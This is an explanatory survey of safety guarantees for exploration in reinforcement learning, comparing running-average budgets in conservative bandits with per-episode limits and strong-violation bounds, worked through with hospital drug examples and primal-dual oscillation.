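# Average and per-step safety guarantees for exploration in reinforcement learning

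## Episodes, exploration and what a safety guarantee averages over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for tasks that need a sequence of decisions. A program, called the agent, takes an action, observes the result, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Learning by trial does no harm in a computer game, but in a hospital or a school each trial affects someone. Researchers have therefore proposed several kinds of guarantee that limit how much an agent may lose while it learns, and these differ mostly in what they average over.

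*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hospital that wants to learn a better rule for treating sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection begins to damage organs. Each patient's course of treatment is one episode, a complete run of the task from start to end. At each step the agent observes a state (the patient's vital signs and laboratory values) and picks an action (a dose of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward reflects how the patient does after the dose. The patient then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that a patient in state $s$ who gets action $a$ is next in state $s'$. This model is a Markov decision process, which means that the current state contains everything that matters for what comes next. The episode lasts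 $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that fixes which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that a patient in state $s$ at step $h$ can expect from there to the end of the episode. The action value $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the hospital gives action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

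$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

The difference $V_h^{\pi}(s) - Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected loss in return from taking action $a$ at step $h$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. If a patient's value is 0.70 under the usual rule and 0.65 after an experimental dose, the dose lowers that patient's expected return by 0.05.

Over many patients the standard measure of loss is regret, the total expected reward lost compared with the best policy, whose value is $V^{*}$:

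$$\text{Regret}(K) = K\,V_1^{*}(s_1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy that the hospital uses on patient $k$ and $s_1$ is the starting state. Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of patients, so that the loss per patient shrinks towards zero. Linear regret means that the hospital goes on losing at the same rate forever.

### Why the agent must explore

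At first the hospital knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, and it learns about a treatment only by giving it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the resulting choice between an action that the agent already expects to yield a high reward and one that may yield less now but will teach it something.

The simplest case has one step per episode and two drugs. Say 100 patients have had the standard drug and 70 recovered, while 4 have had a new drug and 2 recovered. The hospital can calculate a confidence interval around each estimated recovery rate. This is a range that contains the true rate with high probability. Murphy derives its half-width as $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of patients who have had the drug and the constant $c$ depends on how sure the hospital wants to be. Halving the interval's width therefore takes four times as many patients.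 With $c = 1$ for easy arithmetic, the standard drug's interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and the new drug's from 0 to 1.

An optimistic policy treats each uncertain estimate as if it were the top of its interval, then picks the option with the highest value. Here it picks the new drug, which has a value of 1, compared with 0.8 for the standard drug. If the recovery rate on the new drug stays at one half, the top of its interval drops below 0.8 after the twelfth patient, and the policy returns to the standard drug. If the true recovery rates are 0.5 for the new drug and 0.7 for the standard one, each of the twelve patients had a recovery chance 0.2 lower than on the standard drug, for a total regret of 2.4 recoveries.

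A cautious policy compares the lower ends of the intervals, 0.6 and 0, and picks the standard drug. It will keep picking it, because the new drug's interval can't shrink if no more patients receive that drug. Suppose the new drug's true recovery rate is 0.8, which two recoveries in four patients do little to rule out. Then the hospital loses an average of one recovery for every ten patients it treats. This regret grows linearly with the number of patients, so forbidding exploration doesn't solve the problem.

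The same device works for longer episodes. Xu and colleagues estimate the reward of every action in every state and add a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The policy that maximises the total is optimistic. Subtracting the bonus instead gives a cautious policy, which they use as their baseline policy. A baseline policy is an existing policy of acceptable quality against which one measures the learner's losses. Optimistic methods have provably near-optimal regret in many settings. But regret measures only the total loss, so the 2.4 lost recoveries in the example would give the same regret if the whole loss fell on three people.

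### Adding a cost and a limit

A single reward can also hide a harm, if enough recoveries make up for it. To keep the harm apart, researchers use the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999 and which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism in the field. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step, here running from 0 for normal blood pressure to 1 for dangerously low pressure, and a limit $\xi$ on the expected total:

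$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \xi,$$

where $V_r$ adds up rewards and $V_c$ adds up costs in the same way.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that requiring the learner to do no worse than a baseline policy is a special case. The limit is then an exploration budget, which is how much worse than the baseline the guarantee lets the learner do. One budget may cover all episodes, so the learner can save it up by following the baseline for a while, or each episode may have its own budget.

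When a limit applies to an expected total, the best policy may need to choose actions at random. Suppose a strong drug has an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 3, a mild drug has an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 2. A hospital that must give everyone the same drug can use only the mild one. If it tosses a fair coin for each patient, the expected cost is exactly 2 and the expected reward rises to 6. Kushwaha and colleagues similarly explain the general result by saying that a deterministic policy may break a limit that a random mixture meets exactly.

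### Four averages in one formula

Suppose now that the hospital treats $K$ patients while it learns and keeps the average expected cost below the limit:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_{k,h},a_{k,h})\right] \le \xi.$$

This line pools four different things, and a guarantee can drop any of them while it keeps the rest.

The outer sum averages over episodes, so two patients with expected costs of 4 and 0 together satisfy a limit of 2. Technical papers call this kind of offsetting "error cancellation". *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how an agent can keep compensating for a violation in one episode by strict compliance in another. Xu and colleagues observe that under an average guarantee the agent may concentrate its exploration on a single episode at a time, and that existing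 algorithms do so.

The inner sum adds up the costs of the steps within an episode. A patient whose blood pressure collapses for two periods and then stays normal has a total cost of 2, the same as a patient with ten slight dips of 0.2 each. Treating the two as equal is wrong for some harms. Exceeding a torque limit once may permanently damage a robot arm, however gently it moves afterwards. Kushwaha and colleagues give a maximum dose as a medical example of such a limit.

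The expectation averages over two sources of chance. One is the outcome of an action. Two patients in the same state may get the same drug, and only one of them reacts badly. If a drug causes a cost of 10 in one patient out of twenty and no cost in the rest, its expected cost is 0.5, well within the limit.

The other source is the algorithm's own random choice, which is the coin toss in the example of the two drugs. Every patient faces an expected cost of 2 before the toss, but half of them face 3 after it. Efroni and colleagues follow the usual practice of taking the expectation over the randomness of the environment and the policy together, so the result is the same whether a patient's bad prospects came from biology or from the hospital's coin toss. The distinction makes no mathematical difference, but it may matter a good deal to the patient, since the hospital could have chosen not to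 randomize.

### Expected limits and limits that hold with probability one

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways researchers formulate a safety limit. Four of them are enough to show the main differences. In the formulas below, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$. The formulas omit the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight.

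| What the limit applies to | Formula | What it still pools |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_h c_h] \le \xi$ | Steps, chance outcomes, the algorithm's random choices |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_h] \le \xi_h$ for every $h$ | Chance outcomes, the algorithm's random choices |
| Total cost, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[\sum_h c_h \le \xi] = 1$ | Steps |
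| Cost at each step, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[c_h \le \xi] = 1$ for every $h$ | Nothing |

Wachi and colleagues note that the formulas with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward. No row has an index for the patient, because each formula describes a single policy. Averaging over episodes comes in only when the policy changes from one patient to the next, as it does during learning. The survey therefore records whether an algorithm guarantees safety during training or only after convergence, when the policy has settled. In a hospital, the patients treated during training are real, and a guarantee that starts at convergence does not protect them.

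A limit at every step is stricter than a limit on the total only if its thresholds do more than track how much of the total remains. Wachi and colleagues prove that one can rewrite a limit on the total as a limit on each step by setting each step's threshold to whatever remains of the total. With a total of 2 and none of it used yet, the first step's threshold is 2, although a single step's cost is at most 1, so two collapses in a row would be allowed.

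A limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode falls between a limit on the expected total and a guarantee of certainty. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to stay within a set of safe states for the whole episode with at least a stated probability. They show that a suitable limit on the expected total cost implies this requirement, but not the converse. For example, suppose one treatment rule leaves 1% of patients in danger for ten periods each, and another leaves 10% in danger for one period each. Both produce 0.1 dangerous periods per patient, so a limit on the expected number can't distinguish them. A requirement that at most 5% of patients ever be in danger allows only the first rule.

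### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

Nearly every guarantee for a learning agent holds only with high probability, and that probability concerns the data the agent learns from rather than the luck of a single patient. The agent works from estimates, and there is a small chance $\delta$ that its data are so unrepresentative that some true value lies outside its confidence interval. Xu and colleagues state their bound for every episode and every step at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\delta = 0.05$ and the hospital ran its entire learning programme a hundred times from scratch, the bound would hold for all patients throughout in about 95 runs or more. In the other runs, the theorem doesn't limit how many patients exceed the bound or by how much, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of patients are safe.

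A guarantee is harder to give when it must hold for many episodes or policy updates at once. Xu and colleagues widen their confidence intervals as the planned number of episodes grows, but the widening is slow because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. The guarantee of Mestres and colleagues weakens instead. It holds with probability at least $1 - K\bar{\delta}$ over $K$ policy updates, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the failure probability they allow for each update. If $\bar{\delta}$ is 0.001, this lower bound falls to 90% after 100 updates and to zero after 1,000, unless the agent collects enough data per update to make $\bar{\delta}$ smaller.

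Even when the intervals are all correct, a bound on value only limits a mean, because $V$ is the average of an episode's random total reward. Murphy describes distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution instead. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, one patient in five dies on average under a policy with a value of 0.8, and those patients had the same value on admission as everyone else. Suppose the hospital guarantees that each patient's treatment has an expected result within 0.05 of the baseline's. This restricts which treatments the doctors may choose, but a patient can still die of a permitted one. The same is true of a per-step guarantee that compares $V$ with $Q$, because both are expectations. Only the limits that hold with probability one constrain what happens to each patient, and a learner can respect those only where it already has some action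 that is certain to keep the cost below the limit.

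## The case for a guarantee on the running average

A company with a working system mostly cares about its total earnings. It can accept bad days if good ones make up for them, as long as the running total never falls far below what the old system would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of Zonlex, a fictional firm that earns a small sum for every click on its website. Its engineers have spent years refining the landing page. The manager suspects that some other page would earn much more, but Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations and can't afford to be more than 10% down at any point. Ordinary learning algorithms experiment wildly at first and might use up that margin almost immediately.

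The manager has simpler options. Zonlex could show new pages to 10% of its visitors for a while and then pick a winner. But if the two best pages perform similarly, telling them apart may take too long, and if the firm stops early it may miss the better one. It could also run the old page until it has earned enough to stay within the limit whatever happens in the rest of its five-year plan, but then it would have to wait a long time before experimenting. Wu and colleagues instead propose that the learner check before every choice whether it has earned enough so far to experiment without breaking the limit.

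### The constraint

Their setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which every episode consists of a single choice among several options, called arms. Arm 0 is the baseline, with expected reward $\mu_0$. If $\mu_{a_i}$ is the expected reward of the arm that the learner picks in round $i$, the constraint is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_{a_i} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the baseline's earnings that the learner may lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. The guarantee is cumulative because both sides are totals over all rounds so far. It has to hold at every $t$, so the learner can't run up a large loss early and earn it back later.

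No single page is the best for every visitor. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, let the value of each option depend on the situation, for example on who is visiting. The baseline is then the company's existing strategy, which picks some option $b_i$ in round $i$, and the constraint becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r^i_{a_i} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{t} r^i_{b_i} \quad \text{for every } t,$$

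where $r^i_a$ is the expected reward of option $a$ in round $i$. They imagine a manager who hands part of the company's traffic to the algorithm and will shut it down if the loss passes a threshold. An algorithm that would beat the baseline in the end has to last until then, so a limit on early losses helps the learning project as well as the firm.

### How the shared budget works

The gap between the two sides of the constraint is an exploration budget, shared across all rounds:

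$$Z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_{a_i} - (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0 .$$

A baseline round earns $\mu_0$ and raises the required total by only $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, so it adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. Playing an arm that earns less than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces the budget.

Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, first finds the optimistic arm, which is the one with the highest upper confidence bound. It then calculates what the budget would be after playing that arm, counting every arm other than the baseline at its lower confidence bound. If the budget would stay at zero or above, the algorithm plays the optimistic arm. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

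Suppose a hospital's baseline treatment is worth 10 per patient and $\alpha = 0.1$. Each baseline patient adds 1 to the budget. Rewards can't be negative, so an untested treatment counts as 0 and subtracts 9 from the budget. After nine baseline patients the total is 90, and the tenth patient may receive the untested treatment even if it is worth nothing, because $90 = 0.9 \times 10 \times 10$. If earlier data already showed that the treatment was worth at least 5, four baseline patients would be enough. A treatment with a lower bound of 11 adds 2 to the budget each time, so using a treatment already shown to beat the baseline builds up the budget for further experiments faster than using the baseline does.

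The lower bound is deliberately pessimistic. Even if an untested treatment is worth 12, the algorithm counts it as 0 until results come in. It therefore matters whether the algorithm later corrects that value, which Conservative UCB does by revaluing all past trials in every round.

The drug example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. The standard drug has a known recovery rate of 0.7, the new drug's observed rate stays at 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the half-width of the confidence interval is again $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ patients. With revaluation, the hospital must treat 24 patients with the standard drug before it can switch permanently to the new one. If it keeps counting each trial at the lower bound that held at the time of the trial, it needs 71, because the first few trials are always counted at or near zero.

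Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that this pessimism adds more regret than the constraint itself. In a simulation, they gave one version of the algorithm the true rewards so that it could check the constraint exactly. It had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no constraint, while the ordinary version, which relied on lower bounds, did much worse. They then changed the algorithm in two ways. The new version adds up the rewards it has actually received, subtracts a margin for chance variation, and uses a lower bound only for the next choice. If its first-choice arm fails the constraint check, it picks the most promising arm that passes, and falls back on the baseline only if none does. The changes cut regret by more than half in each of seventy simulated bandit problems.

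### From single choices to whole episodes

When an episode has many steps, an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a state from which even the baseline does badly. This makes it harder to choose which totals to compare. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) rejected three conditions before settling on a fourth.

One candidate condition compares the long-run average reward of each policy the learner uses. That average may be far from what the policy earns in the short time it is in use, starting from whatever state the learner is in, so an algorithm could satisfy the condition and still perform poorly.

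Another version of the guarantee compares the rewards the learner actually receives with those the baseline would have received. Garcelon and colleagues call this desirable but impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. If the first patient fails to recover, the learner's total is 0, and no choice of treatment could have ruled that out. One could add an allowance for luck, but it would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the condition would keep getting looser.

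The impossibility has an exception. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee a bandit learner's actual rewards with no failure probability $\delta$. They assume that no reward is below zero and that the baseline's reward is fixed and known, like the interest on a bank deposit. Before each experiment, the algorithm checks whether the rewards already collected would still satisfy the constraint if this trial earned nothing. It goes ahead only if they would, so bad luck cannot break the constraint. The method also works, with a small change, when the baseline's reward varies within a known range above zero. A hospital's standard treatment does not meet this condition, because some patients die under it.

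The third rejected condition takes the expectation over everything that could have happened, including the choices the learner might have made after different results. The hospital runs its learning programme only once, so it cannot estimate this expectation directly. It could rerun the programme in a simulated model, but Garcelon and colleagues point out that the error in the estimated total would grow with time.

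The condition they adopt takes the policies that the learner actually chose as given and averages only over luck in the environment. For tasks with episodes it has a simple form:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_1^{\pi_j}(s_{j,1}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{j=1}^{k} V_1^{\pi_b}(s_{j,1}) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the policy in episode $j$, $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy and $s_{j,1}$ is the state in which episode $j$ starts. This is the bandit constraint again, with the value of a whole episode in place of the reward of one arm. The guarantee holds with high probability.

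The paper's main algorithm, CUCRL2, is for tasks that never restart, such as managing a warehouse. It divides time into stretches and uses one policy in each. At the start of a stretch, it takes all the models of the task that fit the data so far and finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. It then calculates how that policy would do under the least favourable model, adds this to similar estimates for earlier stretches, and runs the policy only if the total meets the constraint.

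Two things make this harder than in a bandit. The algorithm doesn't know how long a stretch will last, so it caps each one at one step longer than the previous one. Returning to the baseline also may not build the budget straight away, because the experiments may have left the warehouse in a state that the baseline would never have reached. In a simulated warehouse, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in experiments, and never broke the constraint. Without the safety test, the same algorithm often broke it early in the run, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

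Both difficulties disappear when every episode has a fixed length and a fresh start. Garcelon and colleagues give a second algorithm, CUCB-VI, for that case. When a new patient arrives, the algorithm computes the optimistic policy and a lower bound on that policy's value. If the shared budget covers the possible loss, the patient gets the optimistic policy for the entire course of treatment. The algorithm doesn't check the budget again until the next patient arrives, so it won't switch the current patient back to the baseline during treatment.

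### When the baseline itself is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows its baseline is worth 10. Kazerouni and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a company usually has plenty of data about its own strategy. If the baseline was adopted recently, the hospital may have much less data about it and would then have to estimate both sides of the budget.

Estimating the baseline's value inconsistently can make an algorithm appear to break the guarantee even when it only follows the baseline. For CUCRL2, Garcelon and colleagues suggest using an optimistic estimate of what the baseline would have earned and a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline rounds did earn, and they admit that this is very pessimistic. Suppose the hospital knows only that its baseline is worth between 8 and 12. Nine baseline patients then count as 72, which is below the required total of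 $0.9 \times 12 \times 9 = 97.2$. Wu and colleagues avoid this particular problem because their algorithm uses the same estimate of the baseline on both sides of the sum.

Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, extends the idea to options that merely resemble the baseline. If a new treatment is almost the same as the old one, whatever makes the hospital overrate one will make it overrate the other, and most of the error cancels when the two are compared. For example, if a treatment is identical to the baseline and both have values between 8 and 12, separate bounds give a worst case of $8 - 0.9 \times 12 = -2.8$, so the treatment seems to use up budget. A joint comparison uses the fact that the two values are equal, so the treatment adds a tenth of its own value, which is at least 0.8. The separate bounds give a result 3.6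 lower only because they count the same uncertainty twice.

Cheng measured the effect in simulations with 20 past observations followed by 200 rounds of live decisions, repeated 256 times. In one setting, where the past data covered a variety of options, an algorithm with separate bounds fell back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds, and one with joint comparisons did so in 19.4%. When the second algorithm also revalued its earlier decisions as the data improved, it fell back in 0.5% of rounds.

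In another setting, all the past data came from the baseline, which is probably closer to what a hospital or a company would have. Joint comparison alone lowered the fallback rate only from 94.1% to 91.8%, whereas revaluation brought it down to 12.1%. Twenty observations of the standard treatment provide little information about how the others differ from it, so the early trials were counted as large possible losses, and without revaluation those estimates were never updated.

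None of the constrained algorithms broke the constraint in any setting. The proof assumes that rewards are a fixed linear function of known features, and Cheng tested only settings that meet this assumption. The algorithm also has an optional reserve, a fixed amount that the learner may lose on top of what it has earned. With a reserve of 9, the hospital in the earlier example could give the untested treatment to its first patient.

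### One hundred patients

With the known baseline of 10, the hospital's budget is back at zero after the tenth patient. Nine more baseline patients refill it, so the twentieth may again receive a treatment worth nothing. Over 100 patients, ten can receive treatments worth nothing without the running average ever falling below 9. The hospital could also treat the first ninety patients with the baseline and give the last ten treatments worth nothing, and the average would still end at exactly 9. The total loss is 100 in both cases, which would be 1 per patient if it were spread evenly.

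This is the most harm the constraint allows. A real learner would usually do less, because it only tries treatments that might be the best, many of which will be worth more than nothing, and it drops a treatment once the data rule it out. But the guarantee doesn't exclude the worst case, and the hospital can't know in advance whether it will happen.

A smaller $\alpha$ reduces how many patients can fare badly, but the worst outcome for any one patient depends only on the lowest possible reward. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the hospital must give 99 patients the baseline treatment before it tries an untested one, and the hundredth patient may still receive a reward of 0.

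Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues both describe their constraint as holding "uniformly" in time, meaning that the total is high enough after every round. This does not protect each person along the way, because the constraint can hold even after a round in which somebody loses everything. The word "conservative" is also ambiguous. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses it for a rule that each round's expected reward must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Under that rule, the tenth patient would have to get a treatment worth at least 9. Algorithms with nearly the same name can therefore treat the tenth patient quite differently, and to tell which guarantee applies, one has to check whether the formula contains a sum over rounds.

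Some of the same researchers think even the cumulative constraint is too demanding. In their bandit paper, Garcelon and colleagues call a check at every step "often too strict in practice", since a manager is more likely to look at the figures every few days. They require the total to be high enough only at checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the learner may take a risk as long as it could still meet the target by playing the baseline from then until the next check.

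If the hospital's only check comes after patient 100, it can give the untested treatment to the first ten patients. If all ten get nothing and the remaining ninety receive the baseline, the total at the checkpoint is 900, as required, even though the running average was 0 after the tenth patient. A check after every patient would allow the same number of patients to get nothing, but only after enough others had received the baseline to keep the running average at the required level.

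Garcelon and colleagues found that the less often the constraint was checked, the closer their algorithm's performance got to that of an unconstrained learner. The learner does need some information about the timing, such as a fixed interval between checks, a minimum interval, or the probabilities of a random one. If a check could come at any moment, the learner must meet the constraint at every step, as it did originally.

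### Who gains and who loses

The best defence of this guarantee is that in many of its applications a single party bears all the gains and losses. If Zonlex's new page earns nothing on Monday and the old page does well for the rest of the week, the firm has had a slightly poor week. Du and colleagues mention an investor who compares shares with a bank deposit, and a start-up that must earn enough to service its debts. Both care about the total. Since the same party bears the results of every trial, a rule that limited the loss on each one would forbid some useful experiments and protect no one.

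The defence can extend to services with many users if each loss is small and easy to undo. For example, a visitor can leave a dull page. Garcelon and colleagues tested their bandit algorithms on a collection of joke ratings, a setting where a bad choice does very little harm.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits*, by Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), applies the constraint to learning from comparisons, which companies use to fine-tune language models. In each round a user sees two answers and picks the better one. An answer's score is its probability of beating the best one available, and the constraint requires the better answer's score, added up over all rounds, to stay above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. When the budget runs out, the algorithm pairs the baseline's answer with an exploratory one, since comparing the baseline with itself would provide no information. The user still sees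 at least one answer of baseline quality.

In other rounds both answers may be poor. Deb and colleagues worry that a user who repeatedly gets two unhelpful answers will stop trusting the system. Their constraint adds up rounds regardless of who is asking, so it wouldn't prevent this if other users were getting good answers at the time. For most questions, poor answers may not matter much because the user can ask again, but they matter more if the user acts on them.

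A stricter budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a few people could still bear the whole permitted loss between them. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, limit the expected total loss against the baseline to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Under the 10% rule, a hospital with 10,000 patients could let 1,000 of them lose everything. A limit proportional to the logarithm only doubles between 100 patients and 10,000, so the permitted loss per patient shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker than the constraint of Wu and colleagues in that it holds on average at any time fixed in advance, whereas theirs holds with high probability at all times together. It also requires a baseline that already tries every component of the possible actions occasionally.

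*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) objects that a budget built up in early episodes and used in later ones can't guarantee that any particular episode stays above a threshold. Its example is a robot that may damage itself while it learns to walk. The defence of the running average fails here even though a single owner bears all the losses, because the damage is hard to reverse.

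Both parts of the defence fail when the guarantee is applied to patients. The loss may be permanent, and the patient who bears it has no share in the other patients' results. The first nine patients gained nothing, because they received the treatment they would have had anyway, and the hospital counted a tenth of its value as credit towards an experiment on the tenth patient.

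## The case for counting every violation without offsets

A running average allows the hospital to harm the tenth patient because it treated the first nine as usual. Some researchers reject this exchange. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue that a learner can't avoid all harm without further assumptions, because nobody can know that an action is unsafe before someone has tried it. They accept that some episodes will break the limit, but they don't let safe episodes offset them. If a self-driving car hits a wall, overly careful driving on the next trip doesn't repair the damage. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

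### Weak and strong violation

Efroni and colleagues proposed two ways to add up violations. If $V_c^{\pi_k}$ is the expected cost for patient $k$ and $\xi$ is the limit, then

$$\text{Weak}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_c^{\pi_k} - \xi \right), \qquad \text{Strong}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_c^{\pi_k} - \xi \right]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Weak violation adds excesses and shortfalls together, whereas strong violation adds only the excesses.

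In the first section's example, the strong drug has an expected cost of 3, the mild drug has an expected cost of 1, and the limit is 2. If the hospital alternates between them, starting with the strong drug, the expected cost is 1 above the limit for odd-numbered patients and 1 below it for even-numbered patients. Weak violation returns to 0 after every second patient, but strong violation rises by 1 with each odd-numbered patient and reaches 500 after 1,000 patients.

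The same thing happens with regret. The best policy within the limit is an even random mix of the two drugs, with an expected reward of 6. The strong drug beats it by 2 because it breaks the limit, and the mild drug falls short by 2. The alternating hospital's ordinary (weak) regret is therefore also zero, even though the hospital breaks the limit for half its patients. Strong regret counts only the shortfalls, which total 1,000 here.

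If the strong total is small, few patients can be far over the limit. If it is at most 100 after 10,000 patients, no more than 1,000 of them can have exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. If it grows more slowly than the number of patients, the share who exceed the limit by any fixed amount or more shrinks towards zero. A weak total of the same size guarantees neither result, because patients under the limit can offset those over it.

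Strong violation still averages over chance and over the steps within an episode, although some methods sum violations over single steps. Because of the averaging over chance, strong violation is zero if the hospital tosses a fair coin for each patient instead of alternating, even though about half the patients still receive the strong drug.

### Why the policies circle the solution

No hospital would alternate on purpose, but a popular kind of algorithm does something very similar. Primal-dual methods replace the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost and look for the policy with the highest score:

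$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda \left( V_c^{\pi} - \xi \right).$$

Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\left(V_c^{\pi_k} - \xi\right)\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A violation raises the penalty and caution lowers it. The policy changes at the same time. In each state, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action value with the penalty already subtracted, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

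The dual method is the easiest version to follow by hand. It gives each patient whichever drug currently scores higher. Without the term $\lambda\xi$, which is the same for both drugs, the strong drug scores $8 - 3\lambda$ and the mild drug $4 - \lambda$, so the strong drug scores higher when the penalty $\lambda$ is below 2. If the penalty starts at zero and the step size is 0.3, the first seven patients all get the strong drug, which raises the penalty to 2.1. The eighth gets the mild drug and the penalty falls to 1.8, so the ninth gets the strong drug again. From then on the two drugs alternate. After 1,007 patients, weak violation is 7 and strong violation is 507.

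A smaller step size doesn't prevent the violations. With a step size of 0.03, the first 67 patients get the strong drug before the alternation begins, and every second patient after that still exceeds the limit by 1. At a penalty of exactly 2, the drugs score the same, so maximizing the score doesn't favor an even mix over any other.

The primal-dual version shifts the probabilities gradually, so each oscillation takes longer. When the penalty reaches 2, the policy still favours the strong drug, so violations continue and the penalty keeps rising. By the time the policy returns to an even mix, the penalty is well above 2 and pushes the policy too far towards the mild drug.

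The average of all these policies approaches the right answer, and the usual theorems are about that average. Using it requires storing every past policy and picking one at random for each new episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the safety limit then holds only on average over this random choice, and that any single policy may violate it badly. In practice, people deploy the last policy, which could come from any point in the cycle.

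Efroni and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that solves a linear programme before each episode. The solution is the best policy within the limit, including the right random mix. But the programme has a variable for every combination of state, action and step, so solving it takes a lot of computation in large tasks. Primal-dual methods need less computation, and most modern safe reinforcement learning uses them. Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak bounds for these methods, and they left open whether strong bounds were possible.

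### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues answered yes by adding two terms to the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\tau}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

Updates to the policy increase this expression, and updates to the penalty decrease it. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly, so the first term gives a bonus to rarely used actions. The second term shrinks the penalty before each update, which now starts from $(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k$ instead of $\lambda_k$. Together, the two terms damp the updates as friction damps a pendulum. The problem now has a single solution, and each update brings the policy and the penalty closer to it, apart from an error that depends on the step size and on how much the algorithm still has to learn about the task.

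Regularisation shifts the solution slightly. With $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised solution for the two drugs gives the strong drug about 60% of the time, for an expected cost of 2.2. With $\tau = 0.01$, the share falls to 51% and the cost to 2.02, but the oscillation takes longer to die out because there is less damping. Müller and colleagues therefore use a smaller $\tau$ when they plan more episodes. The best compromise they found gives a strong violation that grows as $K^{0.93}$.

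The algorithm learns an unknown task by being optimistic about safety as well as reward, so it treats a rarely used action as less harmful than the data show. The budget methods are pessimistic and count an untested treatment as worth nothing.

Müller and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, on random tasks with five states, five actions and five steps. They put reward and safety in conflict, because otherwise the limit is easy to meet and nothing oscillates. They tried six settings of each algorithm and reported the best one, averaged over five runs. The ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the limit throughout, while the regularised one settled down. The ordinary method scored better on the weak measures, however. Changing its step size altered the speed of the oscillations but not their size.

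The simulation used settings chosen by trial and error, because the theorem's settings are so conservative that the benefit takes very many episodes to appear. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the explanation of the oscillations than for the guarantee.
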